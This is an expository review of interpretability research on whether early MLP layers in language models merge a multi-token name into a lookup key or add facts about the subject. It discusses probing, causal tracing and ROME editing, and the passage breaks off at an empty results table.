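# Do early MLP layers merge a name's tokens into a lookup key? Detokenization as an explanation of factual recall

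## How a language model handles a name split into several tokens

Detokenization is the process by which a language model combines the fragments of a word or name into one internal representation. It is needed because these models take in text as tokens, units from a fixed list that are often only part of a word. A person's name can easily be split into four tokens. A model that continues "Pietro Mennea competed for the country of" with "Italy" has produced a fact about a particular Italian sprinter from such fragments.

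Research on how this happens often focuses on the early and middle layers at the last token of the name, where Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, found a strong effect on the answer. Researchers agree less on what these layers do. They may mainly merge the pieces into a key that the model uses to look up stored facts, add the facts themselves, or settle which person the name refers to, so that the result no longer depends on the name. Knowing how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, processes text helps to distinguish these accounts.

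### From text to tokens

Before a model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens. The tokenizer usually uses byte-pair encoding, which keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones, as Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Tokens to Words*. Developers normally fix the list of possible tokens before training. GPT-2, an older model that many of the early experiments use, has about 50,000 tokens, Llama 2 has 32,000 and Llama 3 has 128,000.

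A tokenizer splits text according to how often strings occur, without regard to meaning. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Most names are rare, so they tend to be split into several tokens. In an example from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), Pietro Mennea's name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", which is also an English noun, and "nea", which isn't a word.

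A word's tokens therefore provide little information about its meaning. A tokenizer can split "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and no rule derives the meaning of the word from the meanings of those two tokens. Feucht and colleagues conclude that a model needs some kind of storage for such cases. The problem is worse with names. Someone who has never heard of Mennea might guess from the sound of the name that he was Italian, but could not guess that he was a runner.

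The same word can also be tokenized in different ways. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the example of "table", which may be a single token or "ta" followed by "ble" but should mean the same thing either way.

### The residual stream and the two kinds of layer

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector, or list of numbers, that it learned in training. A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. In the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, this vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through that model's 32 layers, each of which adds something to it.

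Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added at that position. Its value at a given layer is the state. Each layer changes the state as follows:

state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output

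Every token position has its own residual stream, so the four tokens of Mennea's name have four streams. What one layer adds to a stream stays available to all later layers, unless one of them adds something that cancels it. A vector that identifies a name can therefore remain in the stream while later layers add facts.

The two outputs in the sum come from two parts with different jobs. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and at any given position each head goes through the same steps:

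- It gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one. The weights add up to one.
- It applies a linear transformation to the state at each of these positions and takes the weighted average of the results.
- It transforms this average once more and adds it to the stream at the current position.

An MLP layer, also called a feed-forward layer, is a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. It processes each position separately, transforming the state there and adding the result to the same stream. It can therefore use "Piet" at the position of "nea" only if attention has already brought some information about "Piet" there.

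In GPT-2, the input to each MLP layer includes the output of attention in the same layer. GPT-J, another model often used in this research, runs attention and the MLP in parallel on the same input, so each MLP layer can use only what attention gathered in earlier layers. In such a model, the first MLP layer processes each token separately and cannot merge a name's tokens.

### Why the last token of the name matters

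Models of this kind learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so their designers block attention to later positions by giving those positions a weight of zero. The state at "Piet" therefore depends only on "Piet" and the text before it, and would be the same if the name had turned out to be Piet Mondrian. At "Men" three of the four pieces are available. Attention can collect all four only at "nea", which is why Geva and colleagues concentrate on that position. It is known as the last subject token, where the subject is whatever the question is about.

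Feucht and colleagues use the Space Needle, the tower in Seattle, as an example. A model cannot usefully add information about Seattle at "Space", because the text may turn out to be about a space station or the film *Space Jam*. They add that this is not a strict rule. After "The", "E" and "iff", there is little doubt that the name is the Eiffel Tower, and a model might well start adding information about such a famous name before it is complete.

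The last subject token is the earliest position where the whole name is sure to be available, but the architecture does not force a model to finish merging the name there either. Later positions can also attend to all four pieces of Mennea's name and could in principle merge them.

The left-to-right order has another consequence. In "Pietro Mennea competed for the country of", the words that say what is wanted come after the name. The state at "nea" is the same whether the sentence goes on to his country, his event or his year of birth. If the early layers retrieve facts at that position, they have to do so with no information about which fact the sentence will need, so they would have to retrieve a good many. If they only build a key, the retrieval can wait until the rest of the question is in. (A prompt that puts the question before the name is different, since attention can then carry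 the question to the name.)

### Neurons as pairs of keys and values

An MLP layer computes a sum. With x for the state it receives, and leaving out some rescaling, the formula is

MLP(x) = f(k₁·x + b₁) v₁ + f(k₂·x + b₂) v₂ + … + f(kₙ·x + bₙ) vₙ

Each term belongs to one hidden unit, or neuron. The vector k has the same length as the state, and the product k·x is large when the state points in the direction of k. The number b shifts this product up or down. The function f is nonlinear; a common choice sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, and the layer adds the vector v to the stream in proportion to it. A neuron therefore pairs an input pattern, k, with an output vector, v. A layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the state has entries.

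The best-known interpretation of this formula comes from *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which treats each k as a key and each v as the value stored under it. An input that matches a key retrieves its value, much like looking up a word in a dictionary, except that an input can match a key partially and many neurons can be active at once, so the output is a blend of many values. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters of a standard transformer, which makes them an obvious place to look for stored facts.

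A neuron can detect a combination of tokens. For example, suppose attention has copied a trace of "Men" to the position of "nea", and a neuron's key has a dot product of 1 with that trace and 1 with the embedding of "nea". With a bias b of −1.5, the total is −0.5 if only one of the two is present, and f turns it into zero. If both are present, the total is 0.5, and the neuron adds half of its value vector to the stream. Without the nonlinear f, the layer would handle each piece separately and add up the results, so "Men" would contribute the same amount whatever came next. A neuron could detect all four pieces of the name in the same way with a lower b, or several layers could build up the match gradually.

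Meng and colleagues apply the key-value idea to the whole layer. In their version, the activations of all the neurons form one key, and the neurons' output vectors together act as a memory that returns the value associated with that key. Attention heads also have "keys" and "values", but these are unrelated to either version.

The formula describes GPT-2 and similar models. More recent families such as Llama and Gemma use gated MLP layers, which Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. A gated neuron still pairs an input pattern with an output vector, but it has two input vectors. It computes how strongly the input matches each one, applies the nonlinear function to one of the matches, and multiplies the results. Its activation can be strongly negative as well as positive, so the same neuron can add its output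 vector in one context and subtract it in another.

### Three readings of the early MLP layers

If a set of early neurons responds to the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" and writes an output vector at the last token, the formula does not specify what that vector contains.

The early MLP layers may merge the tokens into only a lookup key, a state that distinguishes the name "Pietro Mennea" from other names but doesn't itself show anything about the man. A library shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its plot. Later components would then respond to the key by supplying the facts. The term "detokenization" goes back to *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which described early layers as "de-tokenizing", or mapping the artificial structure of tokens to more natural units of meaning. Kaplan and colleagues describe the merging as itself a retrieval,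 in which attention gathers the pieces at the last token and the MLP layers then supply a representation of the whole word from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter also describe attention as carrying the signal, but in their account the MLP layer composes the word from that signal and the last piece.

Alternatively, the neurons in the early MLP layers may add facts about the subject to the state at its last token, in a form that later layers can read directly. Geva and colleagues, whose paper is the source of the Mennea example, call this enrichment. For Mennea, the added attributes would include Italy, athletics and the 200 metres. The model would then only have to select the requested attribute and carry it to the end of the sentence.

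The remaining possibility is that the output represents the person. Such an abstract entity representation stays the same across different names for one entity and differs between entities that share a name. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) describe two difficulties it has to overcome, ambiguity ("Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle) and variability ("Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" name the same team). The lookup keys for "Pietro Mennea" and plain "Mennea" need not have anything in common, but an abstract entity representation would have to be the same for both, and would have to change if the text were about a different person called Pietro Mennea. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, between "canonical entity identity" and surface token patterns.

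These readings compete as claims about what the early layers mainly do, but they can also describe successive stages of one process. A model could merge the tokens in its first few layers, identify the person a little later, and then add what it has stored about him, all in the same residual stream. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes a sequence of this general kind, in which detokenization is followed by "feature engineering", where the model builds features that depend on context. The stages could also happen in a single step. A neuron that responds only to the full name and writes "athletics" directly into the stream both merges the tokens and enriches the subject, without producing a separate key.

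### Probes and ablation

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of tool. One is the probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's states. For example, a probe might read an athlete's sport from the state at the last token of the athlete's name. A successful probe shows that the information is there in an accessible form, but the model may not use it.

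To ablate a component, researchers replace its contribution with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on a different input, and measure what changes. If the model then fails to name Mennea's country, the component mattered for the answer, but researchers can't tell from the failure whether it supplied the fact or the key used to look it up.

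## What would distinguish a lookup key from an enriched representation

Suppose the state at "nea" contains only a lookup key for the name "Pietro Mennea". Someone with a list of such keys and a sports encyclopedia could still find Mennea's country, event and year of birth by matching the key to his name and looking him up, even if the model hadn't retrieved any of these facts yet. Decoding a fact from a state is therefore evidence of enrichment only if the decoder could not have supplied the fact itself.

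### What a decoder can supply

States identify the text that produced them. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely give different states at their last token. The state depends smoothly on the model's parameters, and the parameter settings that give two different prompts the same state are so rare that random initialization followed by ordinary training has zero probability of reaching one. They also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two equal in any layer of any model they tested. Given the states at every position in one layer of GPT-2, they could reconstruct the exact text. They point out that a probe's failure to find information does not mean the information is missing.

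Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already worked out what this means for probes. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Computing one thing from another can preserve this information or lose some of it, but cannot increase it. If every text has its own state, one can in principle compute the state from the text and the text from the state, so neither step loses anything:

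information about a property in the state = information about that property in the text

The written name, the state after a few layers and the state after the last layer all contain the same amount of information about Mennea's country, because the name identifies the country for anyone who knows who Mennea was. Pimentel and colleagues suggest that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead of the amount of information.

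How easily a property can be extracted depends on the kind of decoder allowed. For example, a state might be a single number, h = a − b, where a and b are features that are positive when active, rarely active, and almost never active together. A decoder that sets negative numbers to zero recovers a from h, and b from −h, with hardly any error. A linear decoder can only rescale h and add a constant. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when two features share one dimension this way, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

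Most researchers use only linear decoders, which makes "the state contains the fact" a claim that could be false. Linear decoders also suit factual recall because attention heads read states linearly. If Mennea's country is linearly readable at "nea", a head can carry it to the end of the sentence as it stands. If the state contains only a key, some later MLP layer first has to use the key to retrieve the country. However, those later layers can also use information that no linear decoder finds, so a linear test can miss some of what the model uses.

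Researchers still need a restriction when they intervene on the model instead of only reading its states. To test whether a network follows some algorithm, they match parts of its states to the algorithm's variables, swap those parts between two inputs, and check whether the answer changes as it should. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated. They even got a perfect score from untrained language models with random weights.

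Even a linear probe can memorize. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) randomly assigned each word in a vocabulary one of 45 labels, then trained probes to predict the label from the word's state in ELMo, an older language model. Since the labels played no part in ELMo's training, any accuracy above chance had to come from the probe. An MLP probe reached 92.8% and a linear probe 71.2%, while both scored about 97% on real parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real task and the random one selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, still presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

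Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible probe for the random task is a memorizer, which stores the label of every word it has seen and guesses the most frequent label for the rest. Their objection suggests that a probe for names is better tested only on names absent from its training data. When a model's states have more entries than there are names, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, so its accuracy on its training names means very little. For example, researchers at Google DeepMind studied about 1,500 athletes in Pythia 2.8B, whose states have 2,560 entries.

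### Four names and a sum

The same Google DeepMind researchers use four names to show why a model needs to process a name before it can look anything up. In their example, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan played basketball, but two hypothetical people named Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan did not.

Suppose attention has brought the first name to the last subject token and the state there is just the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. A linear probe gives each state a score and answers "basketball" if the score exceeds a threshold. The score of a sum is the sum of the scores, so

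score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four tokens. For instance, let "Michael" score 3, "Tim" 1, "Jordan" 2 and "Duncan" 4. The two players then score 5 each, Tim Jordan scores 3 and Michael Duncan scores 7. Any threshold that lets in the players also lets in Michael Duncan. Other numbers don't help. If both players are above a threshold t, their scores add up to more than 2t, and so do the scores of the other two, which means that at least one of those is above t as well.

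This argument depends on the state being a sum, which Google DeepMind researchers found is close to true for two-token names after the first two layers of Pythia 2.8B. It also depends on the names sharing tokens. If every basketball player had a unique surname, a probe could learn the surnames alone, without using how they combine with first names.

A neuron that responds only to a combination of tokens, like the one for "Men" and "nea", can break the pattern. Let "first" be 1 if the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let "last" be 1 if the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero.

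| Name | first | last | ReLU(first + last − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes a logical AND. A second neuron can do the same for "Tim" and "Duncan". The sum of the two outputs is 1 for each player and 0 for the other two names, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

The table also suggests a way to measure how far any quantity in a model departs from a sum. The measure is the quantity's value for Michael Jordan plus its value for a name with neither token, minus its values for another Michael and for another Jordan. The result is 0 for a sum, 1 for an AND, and −1 for an OR, which is active if either token is present. Google DeepMind's researchers call this the non-linear excess and average it over many names.

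With 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames, one neuron for each possible full name would require a million neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a design that needs fewer, in which each neuron takes input from a random subset of the tokens and becomes active when at least two of them are present. No neuron is specific to Michael Jordan, but the average activation of all neurons that take input from both "Michael" and "Jordan" is close to 1 for his name and close to 0 for other names, as long as only a few tokens are present at a time.

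Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough MLP layer with random weights makes every such pair linearly readable. Their theorem concerns idealized yes-or-no inputs, but it matters for the choice between readings because an untrained layer can produce a usable key but could not supply the fact that Jordan played basketball. Google DeepMind's researchers therefore compare the merging step to a hash function, which gives even similar inputs unrelated, random-looking outputs. In their two-stage account, which they call "hash and lookup", some layers produce the key and later ones map it to facts.

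Finding AND neurons in early layers would not settle what those layers do, because one neuron can both merge tokens and retrieve a fact. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to "Eiffel" together with "Tower" and adds the information that the current token is in Paris. The word "detokenization" is also ambiguous. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), some authors use it for mapping multi-token words to a "semantic representation", and others for combining tokens into coherent entities.

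### One axis per name, or one for basketball

A lookup key and an enriched representation differ in how the model's states for different people relate to one another. One could test this by training a linear probe to predict sport from the states of two athletes, Michael Jordan (basketball) and George Brett (baseball), and applying it to Tim Duncan.

If the states are pure keys, each name has its own axis. Jordan's state is (1, 0, 0), Brett's is (0, 1, 0) and Duncan's is (0, 0, 1). The probe learns a positive weight for Jordan's axis and a negative one for Brett's. It learns nothing about the third axis, because that entry was zero in both training examples. Duncan's score is therefore zero, which favors neither class. Adding a thousand more athletes to the training data would not change this, because each would have a separate axis.

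If the early layers have enriched the states, those for Jordan and Duncan both have a large component along a shared "basketball" axis, and Brett's does not. The weight that the probe learned from Jordan then also works for Duncan. A probe can classify its training names perfectly using either lookup keys or enriched states, so distinguishing the two requires testing it on held-out names of people the model has learned about.

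A real model represents far more names than it has dimensions, so it can't give every key its own axis. The keys can still be nearly perpendicular, in which case a held-out name overlaps slightly and haphazardly with the training names, and the probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer. Google DeepMind's researchers describe the contrast as one between microfeatures, such as being Michael Jordan, and macrofeatures, which many examples share. A macrofeature, such as having the first name George, can still be useless for the question.

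A successful held-out probe doesn't rule out a key, since a state can contain both a key and the attribute. The model also may not use what a probe finds, so Shi and colleagues place probe results near the bottom of their scale of evidence and reserve the top for experiments that change a feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. A failed probe doesn't establish a key either, because an abstract entity representation could also give every person an unrelated axis. A held-out probe for sport would then do no better on that representation than on keys for names.

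### Where the predictions differ

The two readings lead to different expectations in several experiments.

| Test | If early layers only build a key | If early layers add facts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on held-out names | Chance until a later lookup | Accuracy rises in the early layers |
| Familiar and invented names | Much the same treatment | More for the layers to add to familiar names |
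| Ablating early neurons one by one | A neuron that matters for one fact about a person matters for the others | Different facts can depend on different neurons |
| Names of one token | Little need for early MLP layers | As much need as for longer names |
| Two names for one person | States can be unrelated | States share the person's attributes |

**Held-out probes.** The main difficulty with this test is that the answer can often be guessed from the name. *E-BERT* (2019) gives the example of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Guessing his native language from the sound of his name gives the wrong answer, but the same method works for most people, so the paper removes overly helpful names from a set of factual questions. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) makes a similar point about Astrid Lindgren and Sweden, and finds that causal tracing gives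 different patterns when a model recalls a fact and when it guesses. Country and language are therefore poor attributes for this test. An athlete's sport is better but not perfect, because a rare surname may belong to one famous player, and the model could store his sport in the embedding of that single token.

Researchers can allow for such hints by comparing the probe with one given only the separate token embeddings. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) go further and measure what a state makes predictable beyond what the baseline already does. Keeping only the names that the model answers correctly doesn't rule out lucky guesses, because a model guessing among three sports would get about 333 of 1,000 unknown athletes right. Google DeepMind's researchers tried to limit such guesses by requiring a probability above 50% for the correct sport.

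The curve over layers rose fairly smoothly in Pythia 2.8B, whereas a clean split between building a key and looking it up would produce a sudden jump at the lookup. But if the model looks up different names in different layers, the average over names will be smooth even when each lookup is sudden. A smooth rise does rule out a block of early layers that only hashes names.

One test is to compare how the model processes familiar names, such as "Michael Jordan", and invented combinations of names, for instance by measuring the size of the MLP outputs. A random hash would process both in the same way, whereas the model can add facts only about people it has learned about. A difference would therefore be evidence against pure hashing, but much weaker evidence against keys in general. Google DeepMind's researchers note that training would tend to make the keys of known names more prominent and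 easier to separate. The inner lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues propose would also respond differently to familiar names, even if its entries contained no facts. Some invented combinations will also turn out to be the names of real people.

If every fact about Jordan depends on one key, damaging the key should affect recall of his sport, team and shirt number together. The neurons that later look up those facts need not overlap, since one could respond to the keys of all basketball players and another to those of everyone who played in Chicago. The test therefore works only if one knows which layers build the key. It also can't distinguish a key from every form of enrichment. In what Google DeepMind's researchers call single-step detokenization, each AND neuron writes all the known facts about a person at once, so the same neurons should matter for every fact, as they would with a key.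 In the layers those researchers examined, the facts about Jordan mostly did not depend on the same neurons.

However, a low correlation between facts does not rule out a shared key. Different lookups may read different parts of the key, so removing one neuron's contribution could disrupt recall of the team but not the sport. Other neurons may also compensate for the missing one. A high correlation can also mislead if the two answers are of the same type, such as two years.

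A one-token name has no pieces to merge. If recalling facts about it depends on the early MLP layers as heavily as it does for longer names, merging cannot be those layers' main function. Weaker dependence would be less informative, because names that a tokenizer keeps whole tend to be frequent. The model may have stored facts about their bearers directly in the embedding, which would also reduce the need for early enrichment. The early layers may still be needed to determine what a one-token name refers to, since "Jordan" could mean a country, a river or one of several people.

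The first MLP layer needs separate treatment. In Pythia, as in GPT-J, it runs in parallel with attention and acts as a second embedding of each token, so ablating it would harm recall for one-token names even if the other early layers only merged tokens.

**Aliases and shared names.** "Muhammad Ali" and "Cassius Clay" name the same boxer but have no words in common, so a strong similarity between their states would be evidence against pure lookup keys. The similarity could come from shared attributes, such as boxing and the United States, or from a representation of the man himself. To separate these possibilities, researchers need to compare Ali's two names with the names of other American heavyweights, who share many of his attributes. Overlapping aliases, like "Pietro Mennea" and "Mennea", are less useful because their states may be similar just because they share tokens. An alias that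 the model has never connected with the person is not useful either.

Shared names test the opposite case: Michael Jordan is the name of both the basketball player and a well-known computer scientist. Even an abstract entity representation can distinguish the two men only if the text before the name makes clear which one is meant. But attention can change the state at "Jordan" just by copying the word "professor" from earlier in the sentence, so researchers also have to check that the difference concerns the man and not just the words around his name.

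## Causal tracing, and the control of one-token names

Causal tracing measures which of a model's states bring back the right answer after the input has been damaged. Meng and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name. However, layers that only merged the name into a lookup key could produce the same result. One way to check is to trace one-token names, which have nothing to merge.

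### Three runs on the Space Needle

Meng and colleagues run the model three times on each prompt. One of their examples is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle".

- In the clean run, they feed in the prompt as it is and save every state.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of all the tokens in the name, so that the model loses track of what the sentence is about. The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the model's token embeddings.
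- In the restored run, they use the noisy embeddings again, but at one position and one layer they overwrite the state with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

With P for the probability of the right answer, they define two quantities:

total effect = P(clean run) − P(corrupted run)

indirect effect of a state = P(run with that state restored) − P(corrupted run)

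*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace of GPT-J on a similar prompt, in which the damage lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The noise reduced the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last subject token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of that effect. This was the peak of what they call the early site. They also found a late site at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from the final state there.

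The peak at layer 15 is an average, and the best layer differs between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer at the last subject token for each prompt, the probability rose to 19.5%, about 11 points above the corrupted run.

They then restored the outputs of MLP layers or attention instead of whole states. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention outputs had the larger effect.

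Meng and colleagues tested whether the last subject token stands out only because it is the last noisy one by repeating the experiment with noise on the following token as well. The effects were somewhat smaller, but the early site stayed at the last subject token.

### Severing the MLP layers

A restored state can affect the answer directly or through later MLP layers. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues again restored a clean state at the last subject token, but held the MLP outputs at that position to their values from the corrupted run. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Evidently, the low-layer states contain something that MLP layers at the same position still have to process, and this processing is complete by the higher layers.

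Meng and colleagues report that MLP outputs "begin to switch from acting as keys to values" at about layer 18. On their account, much of the earlier MLP layers' output serves as a key for later layers.

Severing attention instead does not produce the changeover, but this is weak evidence that attention does little at the last subject token. In the restored run, only the state at "le", the last token of "Needle", is clean. The states at "Space" and "Need" are still noisy, so attention can bring only noisy versions of them to "le", whether or not it is severed. The test therefore cannot detect attention gathering the pieces of a name, which is its role in accounts of detokenization.

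The severed-MLP test also leaves the MLP layers at later positions running. A state from layer 25 may keep its effect because it already contains "Seattle", or it may contain only a key that attention copies to the end of the prompt, where other MLP layers use it to look up "Seattle".

Lookups of that kind seem to occur in two-step questions. To complete "The capital of the country that Pietro Mennea competed for is", a model has to get from Mennea to Italy and from Italy to Rome, though "Italy" does not appear in the prompt. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) traces such questions and finds that the model uses information about the unnamed middle entity at the last token of the prompt to retrieve the answer from deeper MLP layers. There are no "Italy" tokens to merge at that position, so merging cannot be the only thing MLP layers do in recall,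 though it could still be the main thing the early ones do.

### Why the trace fits every reading

Restoring a state brings back everything in it at once, so the probability of "Seattle" could rise for several reasons. The clean state at layer 15 may contain only a key for "Space Needle", which later layers use to look up the tower's city. It may already contain "Seattle" as an attribute, which attention can carry to the end of the sentence. An abstract representation of the tower would also raise the probability.

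Restoring the clean MLP outputs also can't distinguish a merged name from a list of facts. The outputs from ten layers contain whatever those layers wrote, and either one could account for the 6.6 points recovered. Asking about the tower's architect instead of its city doesn't separate the two explanations, because the restored state is the same for both questions.

Some of the same researchers later traced GPT-J on 501 facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022). They found a strong effect of attention in the very first layers at the last subject token, which GPT-2 XL had not shown. They suggest that this effect "likely reflects" GPT-J "recognizing and chunking" the name. In their account, early attention gathers the name into one vector, and MLP layers 3 to 8 read this vector and add memories about the subject. They chose those layers because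 severing the MLP outputs there makes the most difference.

If they are right, attention does most of the merging and the critical MLP layers enrich the subject. But they did not test the remark about chunking, and the position of the attention peak is the only evidence for it. In the earlier paper, Meng and colleagues had considered two explanations for the same peak. Attention might store some of the facts in GPT-J, or GPT-J might have to gather the name in one or two layers because it has only 28, fewer than GPT-2 XL.

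### Writing a new fact with ROME

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing the facts a model recalls. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats an MLP layer as a memory in which a matrix W turns the key k into the layer's output, Wk. To make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME changes W in a single layer, layer 18, in three steps.

1. It computes a key, k\*, by running the model on short random texts that end in the name and averaging the activations at the last subject token. The averaging removes most of the influence of the text before the name.
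2. It searches for a value, v\*, by gradient descent. This is an output vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at the last subject token. A penalty discourages vectors that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It replaces W with a new matrix that returns v\* for k\* and disturbs other memories as little as possible:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

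C summarizes how the activations vary over ordinary text, and Λ is a vector proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the difference between the new output and the old one. For any other name with key k, the edit changes the output by Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k\*)·k. The outputs for other names therefore stay nearly the same only if their keys overlap little with k\* by this measure.

On 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was rephrased. On questions about similar subjects that should not have changed, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. By layer 18, then, the activations at the end of a name distinguish it fairly well even from names of similar things. (Whether an edit also takes effect under another name for the same thing is a separate matter, which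 belongs with the evidence on aliases.)

A good key at layer 18 is compatible with all three readings. The value shows little about what the layer normally writes, because the search can return any vector that produces "Paris". The search's success shows that later layers can use a fact inserted at layer 18, but the unedited model may retrieve the fact elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited them at several layers. Many facts had their strongest effect in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range researchers usually edit (layers 4 to 9), but ROME could still change them. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero.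 The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for the trace to explain. But they got the same result when they measured performance on rephrased questions and on neighbouring subjects, and when they used other editing methods. They also tried editing tasks designed to resemble causal tracing more closely. In the most similar one, they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, and the trace still explained only about 3% more of the variance.

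They accept that causal tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, and ROME does work better on average at the last subject token than at other positions. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. If an edit works even in layers where the trace finds little, ROME's success at layer 18 is poor evidence that the original fact was stored there.

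### Other sentences and other models

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, object that causal tracing does not consistently separate an early MLP site from a late attention site. The separation disappeared when they traced grammatical choices, such as whether a noun or verb should be singular or plural, and they report that many individual facts also lack it.

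The grammatical traces pose little problem for either the merging or the enrichment reading. The words that determine grammatical choices are mostly common ones, such as "these", which have no pieces to merge and no associated facts to retrieve. The irregular facts matter more, but Meng and colleagues had already published some, and their averages over 1,000 facts still show both sites with clear confidence intervals. Niu and colleagues are right that an average pattern doesn't describe how a model recalls every fact.

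XGLM poses a stronger challenge because it recalls facts without the early MLP effect. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced three multilingual models and found the early MLP site in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM, even for the 1,812 English facts in their data that XGLM completed correctly. They measured effects mainly on the model's raw scores for the answer, before the conversion to probabilities, because probabilities exaggerated the importance of some tokens.

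Like GPT-2, XGLM processes text from left to right and receives names in pieces. If recall always required early MLP layers to merge the pieces at the last subject token, or to add facts there, XGLM should show the effect too. XGLM may spread the work over more than the four of its 32 layers that the experiment restored at once, or do it at other positions, but nobody has established which.

In mT5, the early site extends through all the layers of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the input. The first token of the name matters almost as much as the last. That makes sense because every token in an encoder can attend to those before and after it, so the whole name is available at each of its tokens.

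All three models also rely on MLP layers near the end of the prompt, where attention had dominated in GPT-2 XL. In XGLM and EuroLLM, these layers often produce the answer when no earlier attention layer has done so. A late lookup from a key would produce this pattern, but the late MLP layers may instead be putting an already retrieved answer into the right language. Fierro and colleagues found that the representation of the subject is largely independent of language, while the final extraction is not.

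The widest replication, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), traced 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. At the last subject token, early MLP layers had a strong effect in the GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen 2.5 and the DeepSeek models built on it, early attention also had a strong effect. The DeepSeek model built on LLaMA behaved like LLaMA, so the pattern seems to come from the original model and survive further training.

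They then severed the layers with the most concentrated effects in four models and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
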